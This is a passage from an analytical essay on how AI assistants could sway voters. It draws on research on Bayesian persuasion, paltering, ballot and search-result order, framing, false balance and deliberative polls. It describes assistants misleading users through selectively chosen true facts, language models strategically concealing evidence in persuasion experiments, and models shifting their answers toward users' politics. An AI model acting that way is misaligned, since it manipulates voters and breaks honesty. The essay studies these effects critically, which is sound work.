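The tenants know these totals but not which group they belong to. So each tenant starts with a 30 percent chance of being covered and would vote no. The assistant can look up both facts about any flat.

| What the assistant tells each tenant | Average belief that the measure covers her flat | Yes votes |
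|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0 |
| Whether the building dates from before 2000 | 30% | 600 |
| Whether the landlord owns ten or more flats | 30% | 0 |
| Both | 30% | 300 |

When the assistant gives only the building's age, the 600 tenants in older buildings learn that they have an even chance of being covered, and they vote yes. When it gives only the size of the landlord's holdings, the 650 tenants with large landlords learn that their chance is 300 in 650, or 46 percent, and they still vote no. Each reply is true, and the assistant applies the same rule to every tenant. A company that wanted the measure to pass would report the building's age, while one that wanted it to fail would report the landlord's holdings or say nothing.

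Telling tenants both facts lowers the measure's vote count by 300 if the zero point is the age-only reply, and raises it by 300 if the zero point is the landlord-only reply.

The experiments on conspiracy theories showed that real answers can also shift average opinion. But even when an auditor finds no such shift, the answer may still have affected the vote, as in the tenants' case.

The example is simple because the only question is whether the measure covers a flat. Most political questions have no such short list of possibilities. A discussion on the online forum LessWrong, also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, applies the model to persuasive AI. One contributor suggests that one could list the relevant considerations for a narrow question, such as next week's rise in Apple's share price, but expects this to be practically impossible in most cases. Without such a list, it is harder to calculate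 the best way to steer people and to say what a complete answer would contain.

The prosecutor succeeds only if the judge can rely on his reports. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) works through the same example without that guarantee. If the prosecutor can say whatever he likes, the judge ignores him and always acquits. Kamenica and Gentzkow, who assume the guarantee, think it is realistic when a sender fixes a rule in advance, as a school does when it adopts a coarse grading policy. A company that trains a model and then uses it in millions of conversations is in a similar position, except that users seldom know the rule.

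Partial knowledge of a speaker's reporting rule can help the audience. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025), a judge must infer a prosecutor's rule from a limited sample, and she acquits if she doesn't find his reports credible. With a sample of the right size, the prospect of acquittal makes him reveal more than he would to a judge who knew his rule exactly.

Researchers have also given both roles to language models. In examples from *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a model playing the prosecutor disclosed exculpatory evidence in one complaint but concealed information and selected ambiguous evidence in another. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) instructs its prosecutor model to "strategically reveal the evidence to the judge". The audience in both cases was another model, so these experiments are evidence that language models can select facts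 strategically, but not that doing so sways people.

### Misleading people with the truth

The judge in the model draws only the conclusions that the evidence supports. Real listeners often conclude more, and a speaker can exploit that. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from a lie of omission, in which the speaker does not correct a mistaken belief.

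In their main example, a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems. The car failed to start twice in the past year, but the seller replies that it drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. In the rent-control case, a tenant might ask whether the measure will cap her rent, and the assistant might reply that it caps increases at 3 percent in buildings from before 2000 and that hers dates from 1974. Both statements are true, but the measure doesn't cap her rent if her landlord owns only four flats.

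Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling this car online for a bonus of one dollar. Some could choose between the truth and a lie, and the others could choose between the truth and the palter. The truth gave a 30 percent chance of a sale, the lie 80 percent and the palter 60 percent. Although the palter was less likely to earn the bonus than the lie, 71 percent of those offered the palter took it, compared with 55 percent of those offered the lie. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical, at 4.05 on a seven-point scale against 2.12 for the lie.

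In the later experiments, people who discovered they had been deceived by paltering took a harsher view of it, judging it about as unethical as lying. They thought it was worse in reply to a direct question, and almost everything an assistant tells a voter is a reply to a question.

In a survey of 184 executives, 52 percent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 percent admitted to lying outright that often. These figures call for some caution because there are doubts about data in other papers by Francesca Gino, who co-wrote *Artful Paltering*. Those doubts led her co-authors to record on the website Many Co-Authors who had collected the data for their joint studies. Three of her four co-authors on *Artful Paltering* say there that she was involved in collecting data only for the executive survey, and the fourth does not know. The car experiment therefore seems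 more reliable, though its buyers were imaginary.

Paltering, as Rogers and colleagues define it, requires an intention to mislead. A neutral aim would excuse the reply to the tenant with the four-flat landlord, but she forms the same false belief and changes her vote whether the company designed the reply to mislead her or the model simply wrote about the best-known exemption.

A ban on misleading replies would catch this case, because anyone can check the tenant's belief and find it false. The ban would be less useful for her neighbour, who wants to know whether rent control is a good idea. If the assistant gives him five facts about rents and one about construction, he may favour the measure more than he would after the opposite mix. To call his impression false, someone would first have to say what the correct impression is. Omission alone can't be the fault, since a ten-fact answer leaves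 out thirty facts whatever its author intends.

### Would a sceptical reader force full disclosure?

A strong counterargument is that a speaker gains nothing from keeping quiet if readers treat silence as bad news, so he may as well tell them everything. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, the choice among true facts would no longer matter, because every answer would convey the same information.

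Grossman explains it with a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. He knows how many are in each box and can't lie, but he may be vague. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He can get paid for all his apples only by disclosing the number.

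Milgrom proves a general version for a salesman with many pieces of data. The salesman can always report everything, so he chooses a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, by the same rule that kept the judge's average belief at 0.3. If some estimates were too high, others would have to be too low, and the salesman never chooses a report that leaves the estimate too low. So the buyer's estimate always matches the one the full data would give.

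This argument implies that the age-only reply would not work on the tenants. A tenant who hears only that her building is old enough should reason that an assistant promoting the measure would have mentioned a large landlord if she had one. She infers that her landlord is small, so she votes no. The yes votes then fall from 600 to 300, the number that full information would produce.

She can reason this way only if she knows that the assistant is promoting the measure. If it opposed the measure, leaving out her landlord's holdings would suggest that they were large. A salesman's aim is obvious, but a voter usually can't tell which way a chatbot leans, if it leans at all, so she can't tell which facts it would have a reason to omit.

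She must also know that the assistant has the missing information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A chatbot may leave out the landlord's holdings because it never looked them up or because it kept the answer short, and she can't tell these omissions from deliberate concealment. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome in the prosecutor's example stays the same if he may conceal findings, as long as the judge can verify whatever he reveals. The judge's scepticism forces him to share what he has found, but not to investigate further. A company could likewise have its assistant search the building register but not the ownership register, and the assistant would then have no ownership findings to conceal.

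Grossman also assumes that sellers can't lie and that checking their statements takes no money or effort. The more persuasive chatbots in the *Science* study got more of their facts wrong, and verifying ten statements about housing law would take a voter about as much work as doing the research herself.

Communication also has to be unrestricted, so the limit on length matters again. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N facts. There is then an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that neither side has reason to abandon, in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable facts. With twenty test results and room for three, he gives the best three, and the buyer assumes that the other seventeen are no better than the worst of those. This assumption keeps her from being fooled, but she still doesn't learn what the seventeen results were. Similarly, if an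 assistant had forty facts and room for ten, some selection would remain even if the reader were perfectly sceptical.

Real readers are not that sceptical. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling in a laboratory with 324 people. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and a receiver then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers when it was accurate. In theory, senders should reveal everything above 1. About 95 percent of those with a 4 or 5 did so, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet. Silence earned them the most, because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing.

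Forty-five rounds of practice corrected this only when players learned the true number after every round. Taking turns as sender and receiver wasn't enough on its own, and late in the session general statistics on how often senders disclosed each number didn't produce full unravelling either. A voter gets much less feedback than these players did, because she may use an assistant for one referendum and never find out which fact would have changed her mind.

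Unlike the reader of a leaflet, she can ask the assistant what it left out. That is probably the best hope for unravelling, since a lie of omission works only on someone who doesn't ask. But she will ask only if she suspects that something is missing, and the assistant must then choose again which of the thirty remaining facts to tell her.

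## Is there a neutral order or a neutral wording?

Suppose the two rent-control campaigns agree on which ten facts the assistant should present, five for the tenants' side and five for the landlords'. The assistant still has to put one side first and choose a name for the measure. Either choice could influence the voter even though the facts stay the same.

### The swap test

Suppose also that the assistant has no reason to rank one side above the other. Call the tenants' case A and the landlords' case B. The argument against a neutral order has four steps.

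1. An order that favours neither side stays the same when A and B change places.
2. Every text puts either A or B first.
3. If A comes first, the swap puts B first, and if B comes first, the swap puts A first.
4. The swap therefore changes the order of every text, so no single text has a neutral order.

More complex arrangements aren't neutral either, because swapping the two sides still changes the order. An answer that gives the tenants both the first and the last word, in the pattern ABBA, becomes BAAB. Alternating the facts one by one turns ABAB into BABA. Using two columns doesn't solve the problem, because English readers start on the left.

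Choosing the order by coin toss passes the test. If the assistant shows AB on heads and BA on tails, swapping the sides gives BA on heads and AB on tails, and each text still has a probability of one half. But the voter reads only one text, and neither passes the test on its own.

Social choice theory, which studies rules for turning individual preferences into a joint decision, has a closely related result. Suppose Ann votes yes, Bob votes no, and a rule must name one winner. If the rule treats the options alike, swapping "yes" and "no" on both ballots must also swap the winner. But the swap only makes Ann and Bob trade votes, so a rule that treats voters alike must name the same winner as before. No rule can meet both conditions. Committees get round this by giving the chair a casting vote, which treats voters unequally, by letting the status quo win ties, which treats options unequally,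 or by tossing a coin.

With three voters and two options, majority rule always produces a winner while treating everyone alike, because the votes provide a reason to prefer one option. An assistant could likewise look for a reason to put one side first, such as a lead in the polls. This rule treats the sides alike, since the landlords would go first if they took the lead, but it gives any advantage of first place to the side that is already ahead. Alphabetical order puts the landlords first, but the tenants could change that by renaming their campaign "Affordable Homes". In 1975, the California Supreme Court rejected two such rules for ballots, one that put incumbents first and one that used alphabetical order (Ho and Imai, 2008, *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*).

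The swap test doesn't measure how order affects readers. If AB and BA left voters with the same opinions, the order would still fail the test, even though nobody would have reason to care which text the assistant showed.

### Names on a ballot

Ballots are a good place to look for an effect of order, because officials in some states vary the order of the candidates' names and change nothing else.

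*The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) compared precinct returns from the 1992 elections in Ohio's three largest counties. For each race, officials listed the candidates alphabetically in the first precinct, then moved the top name to the bottom for each successive precinct. Position made a reliable difference in 48 percent of 118 races, nearly always favoring the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percent. The effect was stronger when the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties, when a race had received little publicity and when no incumbent was running. According to Ohio State University's *Candidates Whose Names Are First On Ballot Receive Election Boost*, 3 percent of the races could have ended differently if every precinct had used the same order.

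California orders the names on its ballots by lottery and then rotates them. Officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random, and the resulting alphabet sets the order of names in the first of 80 assembly districts. In each following district, the top name moves to the bottom. Ho and Imai used this procedure to study 473 candidates in statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. They estimated how many percentage points a candidate gained from being listed first, compared with all other positions.

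| Candidate's party | Gain in general elections | Gain in primaries (share of the party vote) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

For the two major parties in general elections, the standard errors are about half a point, so the data rule out a large effect but not one of up to about a point. In primaries, though, order may have changed the winner in as many as 12 percent of races. Ho and Imai suggest that a voter reads down the list until reading another name no longer seems worth the effort. Party labels save voters much of that effort in general elections but help little in primaries, where many of the candidates share a label.

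An earlier analysis of California's 2000 presidential vote found that George W. Bush gained more than nine percentage points where he was first on the ballot rather than last. This is the most striking claim in the field, and it is probably a mistake. Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in Republican registration rates, which were recorded before the election and so couldn't have been affected by the ballot. The rotation of names had happened to put Bush first in districts that were more Republican. When they compared his vote share where he was first with his share in all other positions, the gain was only about one point, which could be due to chance. A guide by the Center for Civic Design (2025) still gives the figure as ten points.

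Researchers still dispute whether name order affects general elections. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, report further evidence that candidates gain from being listed first, and recommend rotating names across voters. Matsusaka (2016), however, found that propositions at the top of the ballot did no better than those at the bottom. The study covered California from 1958 to 2014 and Texas, which draws the positions by lot, from 1986 to 2015.

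Order seems to matter most to people who have little other information. A voter who asks an assistant about a measure she has never heard of could be in that position, although the answer gives her far more information than a list of names would.

### Search results

Search results are closer to an AI's answer because they contain arguments. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson began this line of research with *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), which reports that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Their replication produced a shift of 39.0 percent.

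In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) define these percentages as the increase in the number of people who choose the view that the ranking favours, relative to the number who chose it before. When they asked whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, that number rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 people, an increase of 25 percent but only 12.6 percentage points.

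The participants had no strong opinions on the topic and could spend up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine. It listed the same 30 real web pages for everyone, six to a screen, but in different orders. One group's results ran from the most favourable page to the most critical, and another's ran from the most critical to the most favourable. The control group's results alternated between favourable and critical pages.

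The experiment on fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, shows how much measured influence depends on the zero point. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −5 (against) to +5 (in favour). The average shifts in each group give three ways to measure the influence of the same two rankings.

| Zero point | Influence of the ranking in favour | Influence of the ranking against |
|---|---|---|
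| Opinion before the search | +0.70 | −1.76 |
| Alternating results | +1.43 | −1.03 |
| Coin toss between the two rankings | +1.23 | −1.23 |

Compared with people's starting opinions, the ranking against fracking looks two and a half times as strong as the one in favour. Compared with the alternating results, it looks weaker than the one in favour, because the control group also moved 0.73 points against fracking. Compared with the coin toss, the two rankings are equally strong by construction. With about 130 people in each group, chance may account for part of these differences, but a regulator asking which ranking was more powerful would still get three different answers from one experiment.

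The rankings may have worked mainly by deciding what people read. Someone who opens only the first few of 30 results sees one side, and her opinion may shift because she hasn't read the other. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of order from the effect of what people read by giving them a single page of ten results, with five for each side. The participants had mild views on five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Only the order varied, at three levels of bias. Most participants changed their attitudes, but the change did not differ between the levels. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they had examined. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) also reports that the level of bias in the results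 did not affect attitude change.

Small effects can grow when the same bias recurs. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, the number of people who intended to vote for the favoured candidate rose by 14.3 percent after one biased search and by 22.6 percent after three. If an assistant always put the same side first, its regular users would also meet the same bias repeatedly, and any effect of order on them could grow too.

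Published experiments on order within AI answers are hard to find. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, the experiment on ranked-choice voting, builds on the search-ranking research but did not vary the order. The search studies suggest that the effect of order may depend on how much of the answer a voter reads. A voter who reads a short answer to the end is much like the participants in the study by Draws and colleagues, and the order may hardly affect her. If she stops after the first paragraph, she has read only one side's case, and the order determined which side that was.

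### What a coin toss can and can't do

Suppose voters end up three points more favourable to rent control if they read the tenants' case first, and three points less favourable if they read the landlords' case first. The coin toss then gives a reference value halfway between the two:

E[Y | toss] = ½ E[Y | AB] + ½ E[Y | BA]

An auditor could measure from this point, but AB would then have an influence of +3 and BA −3, so neither text the assistant can show would have zero influence. Before the toss, the voter has an equal chance of seeing either text, which may be all that fairness to her requires. Once she has read AB, she is three points closer to the tenants, and another voter's three-point move the other way doesn't undo that.

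If the assistant tosses a coin separately for each reader, the errors nearly cancel across a city. Among 10,000 voters, the share who see AB will usually be within one percentage point of half, so the average shift will rarely exceed 0.06 points. If the company tosses once and shows everyone the same text, the average shift is always three points. California draws only one alphabet for each election, so its officials also need the rotation.

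Even setting the order by a separate coin toss for each voter doesn't reproduce the result if order had influenced nobody. Suppose a measure needs 60 percent of the vote and there are 1,000 voters. Of these, 800 decide on the merits, and 496 of them (62 percent) vote yes. The other 200 side with whichever case they read first, so the tosses split them evenly. The measure gets 596 votes and fails, but it would have passed if those 200 hadn't voted. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* describes a related problem in ranked-choice elections, where some voters number the candidates in a visual pattern, such as straight down the page. This may affect who wins even when the order of the names is fully random.

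Someone must also decide which texts go into the draw. Ten facts have 3,628,800 orders, and many read poorly because a reply comes before the claim it answers. Tossing a coin between AB and BA keeps each case together, while shuffling all ten facts breaks both cases up. Both methods pass the swap test, but they could leave readers with different average opinions.

### Names and frames

Wording is a little more promising than order, because a name can belong to neither side. If the tenants say "tenant protection" and the landlords say "price controls", the swap exchanges those two names but leaves "Measure K" unchanged. But a voter can't learn what the measure does from the name "Measure K", so the assistant has to describe it.

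A description can favour a side even when every number in it is correct. In a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. 72 percent of respondents chose the certain programme when its description said "200 people will be saved", but only 22 percent chose it when the description said that 400 people would die. An assistant could state both figures, but it would still have to choose which to state first.

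The two descriptions may not mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, the frames convey different facts, and more precise wording would remove some of the effect. But precision doesn't help when the two sides disagree about what is worth measuring. "The cap keeps 2,000 tenants in their homes" and "the cap costs owners $4 million a year" could both be exact, but they describe different consequences of the cap.

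The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a general claim of this kind in their work on nudges, which are ways of steering people's choices without forbidding anything. Their best-known example is a school cafeteria. The food has to be in some order, and the order affects what pupils take, so whoever arranges it influences them whether she wants to or not. Thaler and Sunstein consider having her arrange the food so that pupils pick what they would choose on their own, but what pupils choose depends on the arrangement.

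Critics accept that some arrangement is inevitable but deny that this excuses every arrangement. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish influences that nobody can avoid from deliberate efforts to shape what people choose. For example, a cafeteria manager might put the fruit first because the fridge is there, or to change what the pupils eat. The manager's motive matters for blame but less for measuring influence, because the pupils take the same amount of fruit either way.

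A second weakness in the claim is that, although food must be placed in some order, the order doesn't always make a difference. Every ballot in California's general elections listed some candidate first, but Ho and Imai detected no gain for major-party candidates from being listed first. So an arrangement can fail the swap test and still be neutral in effect, at least compared with the reverse arrangement. Only an experiment can show whether this is true for a given topic and audience.

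### When the user supplies the words

An assistant's wording often follows the user's. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the content of the answer also follows the user's wording. Its dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten disputed political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, with pairs of questions that differ only in their loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The researchers asked ten language models these questions in either multiple-choice or open-ended form, and placed each answer on a five-point scale of political stance.

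Changing the terms moved the models' answers by an average of 0.74 points towards the side that uses those terms. Models with public weights switched from one side to the other in 16.9 percent of the pairs. The three closed models did so in 4.2 percent, but the rate varied greatly between them. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 percent. The rates for free-text answers are less certain because they depend on which language model judges the text.

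The effect was larger, at 1.14 points, when the question contained a slanted assumption, such as that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it contributes to economic growth. Part of that shift may just be the models addressing the claim in the question. The models also adapted to users who stated their politics. The gap between the answers to self-described liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

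Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used questions from national election surveys as their zero point, calling them the "closest available approximation to a neutral baseline". Compared with those questions, the wording of the side they labelled "pro" moved the models' answers by 0.74 points, and the wording of the opposing side moved them by 0.23. Choosing at random between the two slanted wordings would therefore put the zero point, on average, about a quarter of a point away from the survey questions. The difference is possibly because the models respond more readily to terms that match a leaning they already have, but the experiment can't confirm this.

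Careful phrasing may not remove the problem, because differently worded neutral questions can also produce different results. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared questions made by inserting a topic into a fixed sentence with questions that a language model wrote to resemble those of real users. The two kinds gave systematically different estimates of the same model's stance, and the difference was clearest when the questioner took no side.

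Both studies measured what models write, not whether it changes readers' opinions. Still, the choice of zero point is already difficult because the answers depend on how the question is worded. A tenant might ask about "protection from rent gouging" and a landlord about "price controls on housing". If the reference case is the assistant's answer to one standard question, someone has to word that question neutrally. If it is the assistant's usual answer to each person's own question, both people can receive replies that favor their side, and the measured influence on each is zero.

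## Does giving each side equal treatment cancel the influence?

Suppose the assistant has settled its wording, tosses a coin for the order, and gives the tenants' case and the landlords' case a hundred words each. The two cases cancel only if they move the voter equally far in opposite directions, which a word count doesn't measure. If they did cancel, she would end up where she began, and a balanced answer would be a better zero point than a merely factual one.

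### What has to be equal

Giving each side equal space requires deciding who the sides are. Some opponents of rent control are landlords, and others are campaigners for public housing who think the measure is too weak. If the assistant treats these as separate sides and gives each the same space as supporters, two thirds of the answer argues against the measure. If it merges the two groups of opponents, that share falls to half, but the landlords' case may not represent the campaigners.

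Stray would include the positions that many people hold, or perhaps those that affect many people, whatever their intellectual merit. He thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups when testing whether an answer is fair. He also warns that someone could exploit the rule by making a position look more popular than it is, for instance by planting text in a model's training data. The list of sides can also depend on who is asking. Most people who ask about the shape of the Earth don't need the case for a flat one, but Stray would present it to someone who believes the Earth is flat, hoping they would find the arguments for a round Earth more convincing.

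Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, describe a different filter, "reasonable pluralism", which has an answer present every reasonable viewpoint. The philosopher John Rawls, who coined the term, left "reasonable" vague, and Fisher and colleagues accept that people will dispute where the line falls. The two filters can give different results. In September 2025 the US president warned about paracetamol in pregnancy. A president's health warning has consequences for millions of people, so it would probably count as a side under Stray's rule. But according to the medical review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, news reports that presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid misled the public about the evidence.

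Even when everyone agrees on what the sides are, equal space is only one way to divide an answer. Suppose 60 percent of voters and 25 percent of housing economists support rent control, and the assistant has 200 words for its answer.

| How the assistant divides the space | Words for the measure | Words against |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 100 | 100 |
| By support among voters | 120 | 80 |
| By support among economists | 50 | 150 |

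Each row follows a rule that someone could defend as fair, but each could leave voters with a different opinion. Dividing the space by votes helps the side that is already ahead. Dividing it by expert opinion roughly follows the evidence, as the essay *A dangerous balancing act* recommends for reporting on science. But someone then has to judge the evidence, and equal space was attractive mainly because it avoided that judgement.

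Two arguments of a hundred words each can also differ in strength. If one side has the better case, an assistant that had to leave voters' views unchanged would need to argue that side less well than it could.

### When equal space misleads

Journalists faced this problem, known as false balance, long before chatbots existed. False balance means treating two sides as equals when the evidence strongly favours one. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) gives coverage of climate change and COVID-19 as examples.

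*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) describes an experiment in which Americans read a mock news article on global warming. In the article, scientists presented research showing that humans are causing it, and contrarian scientists then rejected that conclusion and offered other explanations. About 97 percent of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are the cause. People who read the article estimated 63.5 percent on average, while a control group that didn't read it estimated 68.9 percent. If the zero point is no article at all, equal treatment of the two camps moved readers' estimates about five points further from the true figure.

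The difference barely reached statistical significance. The article also had no significant effect on whether readers themselves accepted that humans are warming the planet, so there is only weak evidence that it changed anything beyond what they thought experts believe.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether readers resist false balance when they know exactly how experts divide. The study used the opinions of a panel of economists from leading American universities. Each of 393 participants saw one statement about economics and a table with the percentage of the panel that agreed, disagreed or was uncertain. For example, 93 percent agreed and 2 percent disagreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules on cars' fuel economy. Some participants also saw two short comments,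 labeled as coming from an economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

On the two issues where nearly all the economists agreed, participants who saw the comments perceived less agreement than those who saw only the table, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the two issues where the panel was divided, the comments made little difference. Koehler suggests several possible reasons, including that people may not allow for how small a minority the dissenting comment came from, and that seeing two opposing camps may draw their estimates towards the middle.

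The order of the comments made no difference to how much agreement people perceived. But when the economist who agreed came first, participants were more inclined to say there was enough agreement to guide policy (3.25 versus 2.87 on a five-point scale). An assistant that quoted one expert on each side might therefore still need the coin toss to decide which to quote first.

The choice of who speaks for each side also matters. In one of Koehler's experiments with film reviews, every participant saw the critics' scores for each film. Compared with people who saw only the scores, those who also read one very positive and one very negative excerpt perceived less agreement among the critics, while those who also read two typical excerpts perceived more.

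One possible remedy is to give the better-supported side more room. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this by showing participants a mock television discussion about a vaccine against an invented disease. In one version, three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers; in another, five advocates faced one. Across three experiments with 887 people, they found no evidence that outnumbering the deniers reduced the damage to viewers' attitudes, even when every guest spoke. Warning viewers about false balance before the discussion did reduce the damage, at least among the university students they studied.

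Telling readers where the evidence lies seems to work better than adjusting how much space each side gets. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement even when the consensus view appeared beside them. The drop disappeared among people who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence. Cook and colleagues found something similar among people who were told about the 97 percent agreement before reading the article, who estimated it at 86.1 percent. No group read about the agreement without the article, so the experiment can't show how much the article lowered that estimate.

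A weight-of-evidence statement ends the equal treatment, though, because readers learn from it which side most experts are on. This is easy to accept for climate change or vaccines. Rent control is harder because it mixes claims that evidence can settle, such as whether construction fell in other cities, with judgements about whose interests should count for more. An assistant could report the weight of evidence on construction and still treat the two sides equally on the rest, but it would first have to decide which claims evidence can settle, and the campaigns may disagree about some of them.

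### What the reader already knew

Even when the evidence is evenly balanced, equal treatment may change the voter's belief. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that rent control will leave the city's tenants better off. Her odds, the probability that it will divided by the probability that it won't, are then 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

The balanced answer gives her one argument for each side. The tenants' argument is that families in another city kept their homes after it capped rents, and it multiplies the odds by 4. The landlords' argument is that owners there converted flats into hotels, and it divides the odds by 4. If the two arguments are independent, Bayes's rule lets her combine them by multiplication:

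odds after = odds before × 4 × ¼

The odds remain at 1, so she stays at 50 percent. But this holds only if both arguments are new to her. Another voter may be at 50 percent because she has already taken the tenants' argument into account, so only the landlords' argument is new to her.

| What the voter had already taken into account | Probability before | What is new to her | Odds after | Probability after |
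|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither argument | 50% | Both | 1 | 50% |
| The tenants' argument | 50% | The landlords' argument | ¼ | 20% |
| The landlords' argument | 50% | The tenants' argument | 4 | 80% |

All three voters give the same rating beforehand and read the same answer. An auditor who knew only those ratings couldn't predict which way any voter's rating would change.

The average for a city depends on how many voters each campaign has already reached. If the tenants' campaign has reached 60 percent of these voters, the landlords' campaign has reached 10 percent and the rest have heard neither, the answer moves the average to 0.6 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 35 percent. In a city where the shares are reversed, it moves the average to 65 percent. The same balanced text helps whichever side's case fewer voters have heard, so the tenants lose 15 points in the first city and gain 15 in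 the second.

A defender of the balanced answer can reasonably reply that it only undid the effect of hearing one side. The voter who fell to 20 percent must have been at 20 percent before she heard the tenants' argument, since that argument multiplied her odds by 4 and brought her to 50. On this view, the balanced answer is a good reference because it brings all voters to the opinion they would hold with both arguments in mind. This standard is attractive, but it allows the answer to change opinions, by 30 points in this case.

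An absence of change isn't always a good sign, either. If the voter who already knew the tenants' argument mistakenly counts it a second time, she stays at 50 percent. An auditor would record no influence, although the voter would have moved to 20 percent if she had reasoned correctly.

The arguments may also differ in strength. If the landlords' argument only halves the odds, a voter who knew neither argument ends up with odds of 4 × ½ = 2, or 67 percent. To keep her at 50 percent, the assistant would have to weaken the tenants' argument or find a second one for the landlords.

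In Cook and colleagues' experiment, the falsely balanced article lowered estimates of the scientific consensus more among supporters of free markets than among other readers. This confirms that the effect of a balanced text depends on the audience, but it doesn't isolate the role of what readers already knew. Free-market supporters may have been more willing to believe the contrarians because action on climate change often means regulation.

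### Citizens who hear both sides

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if people had time to hear both sides properly. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organisers first poll a random, representative sample of citizens. Participants then receive vetted and balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. Finally, the organisers poll them again.

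If balanced treatment cancelled all influence, the two polls would differ only by chance, but they often differ by more. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) analyses four American polls from 2019 to 2023 on taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and AI chatbots, with between 393 and 962 participants each. In its comparison, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points. Earlier research by Fishkin and others found that participants learned facts and that average opinion often shifted substantially.

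These figures compare opinions before and after the whole event, so they can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. A participant might have changed her mind when she read the materials, when an expert answered her question, or when a stranger in her group described what the policy would mean for him. She might also have wanted to agree with people she had come to like. To isolate the briefing's effect, organisers could randomly assign some people to read it and skip the discussion.

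In a rough parallel, the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues found that one tailored message reduced belief by about four fifths as much as a full conversation with an AI, so reading alone can produce much of the effect. But that message argued against the participant's view, whereas a deliberative briefing sets out both sides, and talking with an AI is not much like talking with a group of fellow citizens.

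### A standard that isn't zero

Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls to judge the influence of AI. Their benchmark, published in March 2026, tests whether a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions in the way that deliberation does, not whether it leaves those opinions unchanged.

In their experiment, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals on one of 12 topics, chatted with an AI model and rated the proposals again. The benchmark's 65 proposals came from the four deliberative polls. The six models each came from a different company and included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic. The researchers encouraged them to explore their own views and treat the AI as a discussion partner, and told the AI only to keep its name and maker secret. The remaining quarter, the control group, chatted about travel.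 This control was especially useful because about half the topics concerned chatbots, and simply using one might change people's opinions on those topics.

The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. About 44 percent of participants said that talking to the AI had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the 0-to-10 scale for the general political questions and 1.30 for the questions about chatbots. These averages measure the size of each change regardless of direction, so they include some random variation from people who would have given a slightly different rating the second time anyway. But the researchers report that the conversations shifted views significantly relative to the control group.

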